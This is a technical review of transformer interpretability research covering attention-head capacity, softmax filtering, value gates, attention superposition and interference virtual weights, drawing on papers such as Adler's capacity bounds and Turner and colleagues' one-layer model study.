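The simplest head for this task multiplies two readouts, one for each wanted feature. Suppose ten features of value 1 are active at each position, with random directions in 1,000 dimensions and typical overlaps of about 0.03. If the wanted pair is present, it adds 1 to the score. Of the other 99 pairs, 18 contain one of the wanted features and together typically change the score by about 0.13. The remaining 81 contain neither and together typically change it by only about 0.009, because each contributes the product of two small overlaps.

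Evidence from trained heads is consistent with this account. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few components accounted for an attention score only when a wanted feature pair was present. In Pythia, the scores of heads that help identify a sentence's indirect object generally became concentrated in fewer components during training. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses interactions between features to explain why a language model attends to particular positions.

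### How many pairs one head can check

A 2024 construction estimates how many feature pairs a single attention head can detect. The attention score has to count how many pairs from a fixed list are present. If all feature directions were orthogonal, the product $W_Q^T W_K$ could contain one term $w_i w_j^T for each pair. But this product has rank at most $m_h$, so it can represent only about $m_h$ unrelated pairs.

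The construction adds up the terms for a longer list of $N$ pairs anyway. It then projects one side of each pair onto $m_h$ random dimensions and scales up the result, so that a wanted pair still adds about 1 to the score. Each listed pair that is absent adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ from one side times $1/\sqrt{m_h}$ from the other. With random signs, the total noise is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{m\, m_h}} .$$

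Ignoring logarithmic factors, the noise stays below the signal until $N$ approaches $m\, m_h$, the width of the activation vectors times the head dimension. No feature can appear in more than about $m_h$ of the pairs, because a pair with one matching feature adds more noise than a pair with none.

At the dimensions of Pythia-160M, $m\, m_h$ is about 49,000, compared with 64 pairs for the orthogonal method. But at 49,000 pairs, the noise would be as large as the signal. Keeping the noise to 0.2 of the signal limits the head to about 2,000 pairs. That limit assumes only one active feature at each position. With ten at each, the noise is ten times as large, and the limit drops to about 20 pairs. The construction therefore depends on sparsity as much as the toy model does.

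The limit applies to lists of feature pairs that have no pattern. A head can check far more pairs if one linear map turns each feature's direction into its partner's direction. For example, a head can find earlier positions that share a feature with the current one by comparing each earlier vector directly with the current vector in $m_h$ dimensions. This checks every feature at once, without a separate term for each.

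### The capacity of queries and keys

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves how many relations the queries and keys of a whole layer can store. There are $d$ items, each with its own direction in $m$ dimensions, and $r$ ordered pairs of items are related. For any selection of items in a text, the layer must find every related pair among them. Adler measures the size of the layer by its total key dimension $M$, which is the number of heads times $m_h$, and shows that it must be at least of order

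$$\frac{r}{m} \log \frac{d^2}{r} .$$

The basic proof is a bit-counting argument, like the one for Adler and Shavit's limit on computation. The $2mM$ query and key weights must hold enough bits to distinguish all possible sets of $r$ relations. Adler also proves the bound without limiting the precision of the weights, provided that they stay within a fixed range and that related and unrelated pairs have clearly different scores. For a single head, the bound is about $m\, m_h$ relations, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the 2024 construction is close to the best possible.

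Adler's own construction needs several heads. Each head first estimates which item is present by comparing the activation vector with the directions of all the items it handles. It then looks up a random code for the related item. Comparisons with absent items give small false readouts, and the resulting noise grows with the number of items per head.

Suppose every item has exactly one related item. A single head that handles all $d$ items needs a key dimension of order $(d/m)^2 \log d$. If $d/m$ heads handle $m$ items each, their total key dimension is of order $(d/m) \log d$. With eight items per dimension, the single head therefore needs about eight times the total key dimension of the smaller heads, ignoring constant factors.

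This advantage requires a nonlinear step. If the layer just added the heads' scores, several small heads would be equivalent to one large one. Adler therefore takes the highest score across the heads, or applies a softmax to each head separately, so that a head with no relevant relation has little effect.

As Adler points out, the comparison covers only single heads built by Adler's method. Under its own noise estimate, the 2024 construction needs a head dimension of only about $d/m$, up to logarithmic factors, because only one side of each pair goes through the comparison step. The theory therefore does not prove that several heads are necessary.

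Trained networks nevertheless did better with several heads. Adler trained query and key matrices on 64 to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions, with ten runs per setting. Using the highest score from any head, Adler found that the smallest total key dimension that worked was about $1.19\,(d/m) \log d$ and that the best number of heads increased with $d/m$.

A more realistic test used a complete one-layer transformer with fixed token directions from GPT-2. The model had to memorize a partner for each of 6,144 tokens and then find which token accompanied that partner in the text. It never needed to read several positions at once, because one position held all the necessary information. With a total key dimension of 256 or more, some single-head runs failed completely, and the others reached about 81 percent accuracy. Models with two or more heads never failed completely, and the best were nearly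 perfect. The failed runs suggest that a single head is also harder to train, so lack of capacity may not explain the whole difference.

### Softmax as a filter

A head has to pick out the right position from many others. Suppose the target's score is higher than those of $n$ distractors by a margin $D$, and the distractors all have the same score. The softmax then gives the target a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + n e^{-D}} .$$

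With 1,000 distractors, the target's weight is about 0.13 for a margin $D$ of 5 and 0.96 for a margin of 10. It reaches one half when $D$ equals the natural logarithm of $n$, which is 6.9 here. Doubling the length of the text raises the required margin by only 0.7. Adler uses the same formula as a lower limit on the target's weight when the distractors' scores differ but are all at least $D$ below the target's.

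The softmax works like a threshold that depends on the other scores, whereas the negative biases in MLP layers are fixed. Interference changes the attention weights only if it adds more to some scores than to others.

Random differences between scores weaken the filter because the exponential function amplifies high scores more than it reduces low ones. If the distractors' scores contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{\text{noise}}$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The noise therefore has about the same effect as reducing the margin by $\sigma^2/2$. The table gives the target's approximate weight with 1,000 distractors.

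| Margin | No noise | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The target's own score is noisy too. With a margin of 10 and $\sigma = 2$, if the target's score is 2 lower than usual, its weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.29.

These noise levels are plausible for a head that checks many pairs. In the example with 2,000 pairs, the noise was 0.2 for a signal of 1, so multiplying all the scores by 10 gives a margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Larger query and key weights cannot change the ratio of the margin to the standard deviation. If the weights become very large, the head attends almost entirely to the highest score, which may belong to a distractor. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed noise values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the margin must be larger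 than that for the correct token to reliably score highest.

The margin also depends on the head dimension $m_h$. Adler's softmax construction guarantees a margin of $\tfrac12\sqrt{m_h}$, which is only 4 when $m_h = 64$. Without larger weights, a margin of 10 would require 400 dimensions.

### Why values pass interference along

The head's output is a weighted average of the values, $\sum_t a_t v_t$, where $a_t$ is the weight on position $t$ and $v_t$ is the value there. Once the weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the activation vectors. Suppose reading a feature from the target's value gives a signal of 1 and interference of 0.3. A weight of 0.96 on the target reduces them to 0.96 and 0.29, so interference remains 30 percent of the signal.

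Attention can reduce interference by averaging over positions that contain the same signal. If a head attends equally to four positions that each contain the wanted feature at strength 1, with independent interference of about 0.3, the signal stays at 1 while the interference falls to about 0.15. If only one of the four contains the feature, the signal falls to 0.25, and the average still includes interference from the other three.

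The matrix $W_V$ can filter out some features, but it applies the same filter to every input and is subject to the limits on linear readouts. It also projects the activation vector into fewer dimensions, where random directions overlap more. Their typical overlap is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.125 in 64. A threshold in a later MLP layer can remove some of the interference, but standard attention has no mechanism for removing it based on what a value vector contains.

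### Sink logits and value gates

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) treats this as one of two gaps in softmax attention. The other is that the weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models often put the unneeded weight on the first token, called an attention sink, and make its value vector small. In Wang's largest standard model, the first position received 11 percent of the attention, and its value vector was about a third of the usual length.

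A sink logit fills this second gap. It adds an imaginary position with a learned score and a value of zero, so any weight on it adds nothing to the output. Wang filters interference with value gates, which multiply each value by a number $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the value itself. A norm gate reduces values shorter than a learned threshold, and a projection gate reduces values according to their direction.

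A gate can also partly do the job of a sink logit. If $Z = \sum_t a_t g_t$, the gated output is

$$\sum_t a_t\, g_t\, v_t = Z \sum_t \frac{a_t g_t}{Z}\, v_t .$$

The gate thus shifts the weights toward the values it lets through and multiplies the whole output by $Z$. If it suppresses everything the head attends to, the head outputs almost nothing. To separate the two effects, Wang measured how much a gate improves a model that already has a sink logit.

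Wang trained models with about 10 million to 350 million parameters on educational web text. Wang trained each version three times, and runs with the same random seed used the same data in the same order. The table gives the reduction in prediction loss in nats, with standard errors. A reduction of 0.009 nats raises the probability of the correct next token by about 0.9 percent on average.

| Model size | Sink logit | Norm gate added to sink logit | Projection gate added to sink logit |
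|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
| 50M | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124M | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350M | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

The gain from filtering was largest in the 350M models, where both gates improved on the sink logit in all three runs, by 0.002 to 0.016 nats. But with so few runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for either gate's average gain would include zero. The gain from the sink logit varied more, from 0.001 to 0.027 nats, so Wang's conclusion that filtering contributes about as much as the sink logit at this size is tentative.

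To test whether the gates remove interference, Wang also added parts of unrelated values to the shortest quarter of each head's values, using one run of each version. At a moderate dose, the loss of the standard 124M model rose by 0.110 nats, compared with 0.021 for the sink-logit model and 0.042 for the norm-gate model. The sink-logit model was protected because it gave less weight to the altered positions. The norm-gate model gave them more weight than the standard model did, yet its loss rose less, which suggests that the gate was filtering out added material. But at twice the dose, the norm-gate model did worse than the standard model, because the added material made the values long enough to pass the gate's threshold.

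### What the gates remove

Improved loss alone does not prove that a gate removes interference from superposed features. According to Wang, earlier studies explained the benefits of gating differently. Qiu and colleagues attributed them to the added nonlinearity and sparsity. Bu and colleagues attributed them to reducing attention sinks and the extreme activations that accompany them, and Fesser and colleagues to a head's ability to do nothing. Wang argues that each explanation describes part of what gates do, and that the relative importance of these explanations changes with model size.

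Token identity also explained about 80 percent of the variation in the trained gates' values. The gates reduced punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and" the most. They may therefore have learned mainly which tokens are seldom useful to read, although the tests with added material show that they also respond to other changes in a value.

A synthetic task gave a clearer test because its features were known. Wang placed 64 to 512 features in 64 dimensions (one to eight per dimension) and had a single head identify which of 16 relevant features appeared among 64 items. Most items contained irrelevant features. The keys were random labels, so the attention scores could not distinguish relevant items from irrelevant ones.

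The standard head's error rose quickly as more features shared the space. Adding an imaginary position with a fixed score did not help. The norm gate performed almost as well as a head that received only relevant values. A gate that measures length can do this if $W_V$ makes relevant values longer. When Wang included information about the items' contents in the keys, the head attended almost entirely to relevant items, and the gate no longer had an advantage. Filtering the values is therefore useful mainly when the head cannot use its scores to select the relevant items.

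### Features shared between heads

As well as superposing features within its own queries, keys or values, a head might share work with other heads, in the way that neurons share features. A layer would then carry out more kinds of attention than it has heads, with each kind spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* presented a toy model that seemed to show superposition across attention heads. The task was to learn skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. For example, 0 followed later by 1 might predict 4, while 0 followed later by 2 predicts 5. The value a head reads from the 0 is the same whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

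Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can learn a large number of these patterns without error. The first head always reads the current token and promotes the matching output, such as 4 for 1. If a 0 is present, the second head reads it and does nothing. Otherwise, it reads the current token and cancels the first head's output. Together, the two heads compute "if 0 is present, predict 4" without interference between patterns.

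The trained models divided the work less cleanly, with each head handling some of the patterns. But the number of patterns no longer implied that the heads had run out of capacity, and the researchers were no longer certain that attention superposition was the best description.

Greenspan and Wynroe studied a different task, in which two earlier tokens, each between 1 and 4, together determined the output. The two attention heads usually ranked these tokens in opposite orders. One attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, while the other preferred 1, then 4, 3 and 2. If the text contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3, which ruled out a 2, so it supported the outputs for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attended to 4, which ruled out a 1, so it supported the outputs for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Both heads supported only the output for 3 and 4.

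In this model, the two heads do produce the correct answer jointly. But a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve the task, so sharing was not necessary here either.

A January 2024 follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* came closer to the original toy model. It started with five known attention features, each with its own attention pattern and rule for moving information. The model had to combine them into two heads, followed by a ReLU. The resulting arrangement strongly resembled the geometry of the 2022 toy model. Superposition usually appeared only if the rules for moving information were sparse, with most of their weights zero.

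The researchers defined the five features themselves, so they are unlikely to have misread the task. But they also supplied the attention patterns and let the model add them together. The model had no queries, keys or softmax, so the experiment does not show whether real heads could produce these mixed patterns.

### Evidence from language models

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for whole attention layers to look for shared features in language models. Each replacement had thousands of small units, each of which read a single number from each position and wrote along a single direction. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of a layer, with 64 active at each token.

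Many units had a recognizable function, such as predicting the next number in a series. About 25 percent corresponded to several of the original heads. For example, one unit predicted repetitions of the word "you" and was divided almost equally between two induction heads. This could mean that each head did part of the work, or that the two heads were similar and did the same job.

The method also simplified values more than queries and keys. Performance fell when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the queries and keys, especially below that of the original heads, so they kept the original dimension and let groups of units share query and key weights. Each unit therefore moves one simple piece of information, but the position it attends to can still depend on many feature pairs.

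*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compared two kinds of replacement for layers of an 18-layer language model. In one, each of 100,000 features could combine the attention patterns of several heads, while in the other, each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and its features looked harder to interpret. The researchers said this moderately raised their confidence in attention superposition. They still considered the largest open question to be how heads form their attention patterns.

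Combining heads gives a replacement more freedom, so it could fit better even if the heads were just similar or contributed to the same calculation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) cautions that such methods, including He and colleagues', do not directly test the superposition hypothesis.

### Telling shared features from a misread algorithm

Anthropic's correction shows why a list of patterns spread over several heads is not enough. A convincing test would first have to show that the heads could not do the whole task exactly. Researchers can search for an exact solution with the available heads in a toy model, but in a language model they cannot even be sure that they have divided the task into its natural parts. A narrow dataset can also mislead them about a head, since its behavior may look quite different on a broad range of text, as the Transformer Circuits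 Thread notes in introducing the visualization tool HeadVis.

Interference would be more direct evidence. If two unrelated attention features share heads, triggering one should change the output for the other by an amount predictable from their overlap. The errors should be worst when both features are active, and training on data where they occur together more often should reduce their overlap. The two-head solution for skip-trigrams should produce no such errors, because its cancellation is exact.

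Removing a head would help distinguish sharing from duplication. If the heads are duplicates, the remaining ones should still perform the function, perhaps more weakly. If several features share the head, removing it should damage each of them according to how much it relied on that head. Training a model with more heads of the same size should also let features that share a head separate, reducing the errors they cause in each other, whereas duplicate heads could become more common.

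## Weights that exist only because features overlap

In an attention score, a fixed number $S_{ij}$ sets how strongly each pair of features interacts. Any two features that communicate through a shared activation vector have such a number, which researchers call a virtual weight. If one layer stores feature $j$ along $w_j$ and a later layer reads feature $i$ along $v_i$, the virtual weight from $j$ to $i$ is

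$$U_{ij} = v_i \cdot w_j .$$

Raising feature $j$ by 1 changes the readout of feature $i$ by $U_{ij}$. If a weight matrix $A$ lies between the two features, the virtual weight is $v_i \cdot A w_j$.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described virtual weights in transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Multiplying an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights therefore gives the virtual weights that connect them directly, even if many layers lie in between. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons in earlier layers, and another 100 in later layers, for every dimension of the residual stream.

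### Why a narrow layer creates unwanted connections

In the toy model, the reading and storing directions are the same, so $U = W^T W$. The virtual weights are the squared lengths of the feature directions and the dot products between different directions.

Suppose a network has to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Ideally, $U$ would have 100 ones on its diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere, but its rank is at most 20. If all the directions have length 1, the lower bound from an earlier section implies that the squares of the 9,900 off-diagonal weights add up to at least 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2. Knowing every feature direction exactly would not remove these weights, because they are part of what the network computes.

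A May 2023 note from Anthropic extends this to weights between two layers that both contain superposed features. Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 1 from feature A to feature B. Storing it in the weight matrix also connects any other source C to any other target D, with a strength equal to the overlap of A and C times the overlap of B and D. If the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.4, the unwanted connection has strength 0.2. Two negative overlaps also give a positive connection. If the network needs a connection from C to D, the interference can help.

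This calculation assumes that the network adds up the terms for all the connections it needs, but networks don't always do this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give the example of doubling two features stored as an antipodal pair. Adding a term of 2 for each feature would give a weight of 4, but a weight of 2 already doubles both.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

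Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In one, the interference is the difference between the observed virtual weight and an ideal weight, the value it would have if the features did not have to share a narrow layer. In principle, researchers could find the ideal weights by writing out the whole matrix $U$ and training its entries independently.

The other definition uses the loss. Researchers set one virtual weight to zero and measure the change in loss, $\Delta L(U_{ij})$. If the loss does not rise, the weight is an interference weight.

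The two definitions can conflict. If a virtual weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, the interference is $-0.2$ by the first definition, but the whole weight is real by the second because removing it would raise the loss. The definitions may also conflict in the earlier example, where "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". A network with a separate dimension for every word would not need this connection to copy its input, so the connection is interference by the first definition. By the second, it is real if removing it raises the average loss.

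Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. Substitutes that need less computation include a weight's size, how often it has an effect, and its average contribution to the target feature.

### Real and interference weights in toy models

Olah and colleagues trained the 2022 toy model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a feature probability of $p = 0.02$. They stopped training early because this made the results more like those from a small language model Anthropic had studied before. Coloring a histogram of the virtual weights by $\Delta L$ separated the real weights from the interference weights.

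They then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its training examples. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. When they trained the networks for longer, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still differed.

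Comparing networks trained from two random seeds can expose interference that depends on which features happen to overlap. The comparison is less reliable if the same features overlap in both networks. Olah and colleagues had to avoid setups where this happened, and correlated features could cause it in real models.

A base64 feature in the earlier language model showed a further difficulty, because its apparent interference weights were as large as some of its real ones. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a harder toy model. Instead of copying its input, the network had to approximate

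$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a sparse random matrix and every entry of $v$ is $-0.1$. The network had 128 features, 16 dimensions and separate matrices for storing and reading. The features formed eight groups, with connections only within a group and only for about a tenth of the possible pairs. So only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights should have differed from zero.

In this network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. But the combination of properties the researchers wanted did not last when they trained the network to convergence. The experiment shows that a size threshold can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in fully trained models.

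### A one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To replace the neurons with units that are easier to interpret, they trained a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the neurons' combined output from 4,096 sparse features.

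They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. Logits are the model's scores for each possible next token, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. Nearly a third of these determine attention scores, since each of the four heads has a weight for every pair among 5,120 tokens and positions.

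In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. If each virtual weight could have been set separately, nothing in training would have made this one large.

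This example does not depend on the transcoder, because the direct path connects known tokens to known tokens. That makes it stronger evidence than a strange connection between two extracted features, which could look strange only because researchers misidentified one of them.

The model can still predict "E" because its other contributions favor different wrong tokens. The direct path as a whole, which includes the token's position, scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the neurons score "ATION" highest. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. If each path added 3 to its own wrong token and 2 to "E", then "E" would total 6 and each wrong token 3, making "E" about 20 times as likely as any one of them.

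### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

For a weight $u$ that connects a source directly to the logit of token $j$, effectiveness is

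$$\tfrac12\, u^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. A large weight can have almost no effect if its source is rarely active or its target is very unlikely.

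For example, if $u = 1$ and $s = 1$, the expression is 0.08 when the target has a probability of 0.2, but only 0.00005 when the probability is 0.0001. Helpfulness also depends on which token actually comes next. Removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-su})\big) + \begin{cases} su & \text{if token } j \text{ comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model gives the target a probability of 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 nats when the target comes next and lowers it by 0.135 nats otherwise. The weight therefore helps on average if the target comes next more than 13.5 percent of the time. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.0001 and the target never comes next, the weight raises the loss by only 0.00006 nats each time its source is active.

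"utions" is roughly in this situation. Its weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top of the list consisted of plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

Large weights can be helpful, as they are for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights are to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, however, some of the more effective weights were still harmful.

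Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the whole model. They were also mixed among moderately effective weights, but the most effective weights were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others.

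### Why the model tolerates these weights

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The full model had a loss of about 3.38 nats per token.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 70 percent of the weights, chosen by effectiveness, reduced the probability of the correct token by only about 1 percent on average. Choosing them by size worked much worse. When only 1 percent of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly even when the researchers chose by effectiveness.

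Much interference therefore never reaches the output and does no harm. Sometimes competing paths keep the target improbable, as with "utions". A source and its target may also never be active together, and earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many such virtual weights over millions of tokens. If the target feature has a threshold, a small contribution may also fail to activate it.

In the one-layer model, only about 5 percent of the virtual weights had no measured effect over 537 million tokens, so most of the tolerance must come from effects that are small or rare. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) makes a related distinction for sparse autoencoders. Its measure of effective interference accounts for both how much features overlap and how they are used, so it separates frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In the paper's experiments,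 constrained autoencoders selectively reduced overlap between features that were active together.

Training also cannot correct virtual weights one at a time. About 2.1 million parameters determine nearly 17 million direct weights between tokens and logits, so weakening the connection from "IN" to "utions" also changes many others. If those connections are useful, the correction may hurt the model's predictions more than the original error did.

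### Limits of the one-layer study

The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens. Longer training might have reduced some of the interference.

The model also has no normalization, so each path is a fixed product of matrices. In a model with RMSNorm, a connection's strength would also depend on the length of the whole activation vector. Deeper models have many more paths, and interference in one layer can affect the next.

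The transcoder does not fully reproduce the neurons' output, and some of its features respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues kept the original attention heads, which probably also combine several functions. A connection between two such features or heads that looks like interference could be a mixture of real connections.

Even a perfect filter would leave many weights in this description of the model. About 48 percent of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Preserving 90 percent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. This estimate assumes that the weights' effects add up, but removing several together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. Turner and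 colleagues suspect that other units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech, would give a sparser description.

### Judging a model without its interference weights

Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights, or treat them as much less important, when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced. Training does not favor connections that do not reduce the loss, so these are unlikely to be part of a mechanism that the model relies on. They would still consider interference weights for other purposes, partly because interference may contribute to adversarial examples.

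This argument relies on measuring effectiveness and helpfulness on ordinary text, which can miss rare mechanisms. A mechanism that acts on one token in a billion has a better than even chance of never acting in a sample of 537 million tokens. Its weights would then look as inert as interference, even if they produced an important behavior. Competition can also fail on unusual inputs, for example if the paths that normally suppress a wrong token are inactive.

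Some filters also discard useful inhibition. In the one-layer model, one feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Attention sends it similar input at line breaks and at other blank spaces, but strong negative weights from the other spaces keep it inactive there. A filter that keeps only connections between features that are active together would remove these weights, and the feature would seem to respond to the wrong tokens. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating whether the target feature would have become active without the weight.

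Removing ineffective weights is therefore reasonable when explaining what a model does on familiar text. To predict its behavior on rare or adversarial inputs, researchers would need to keep all the weights or show that the reduced model behaves the same way on those inputs.
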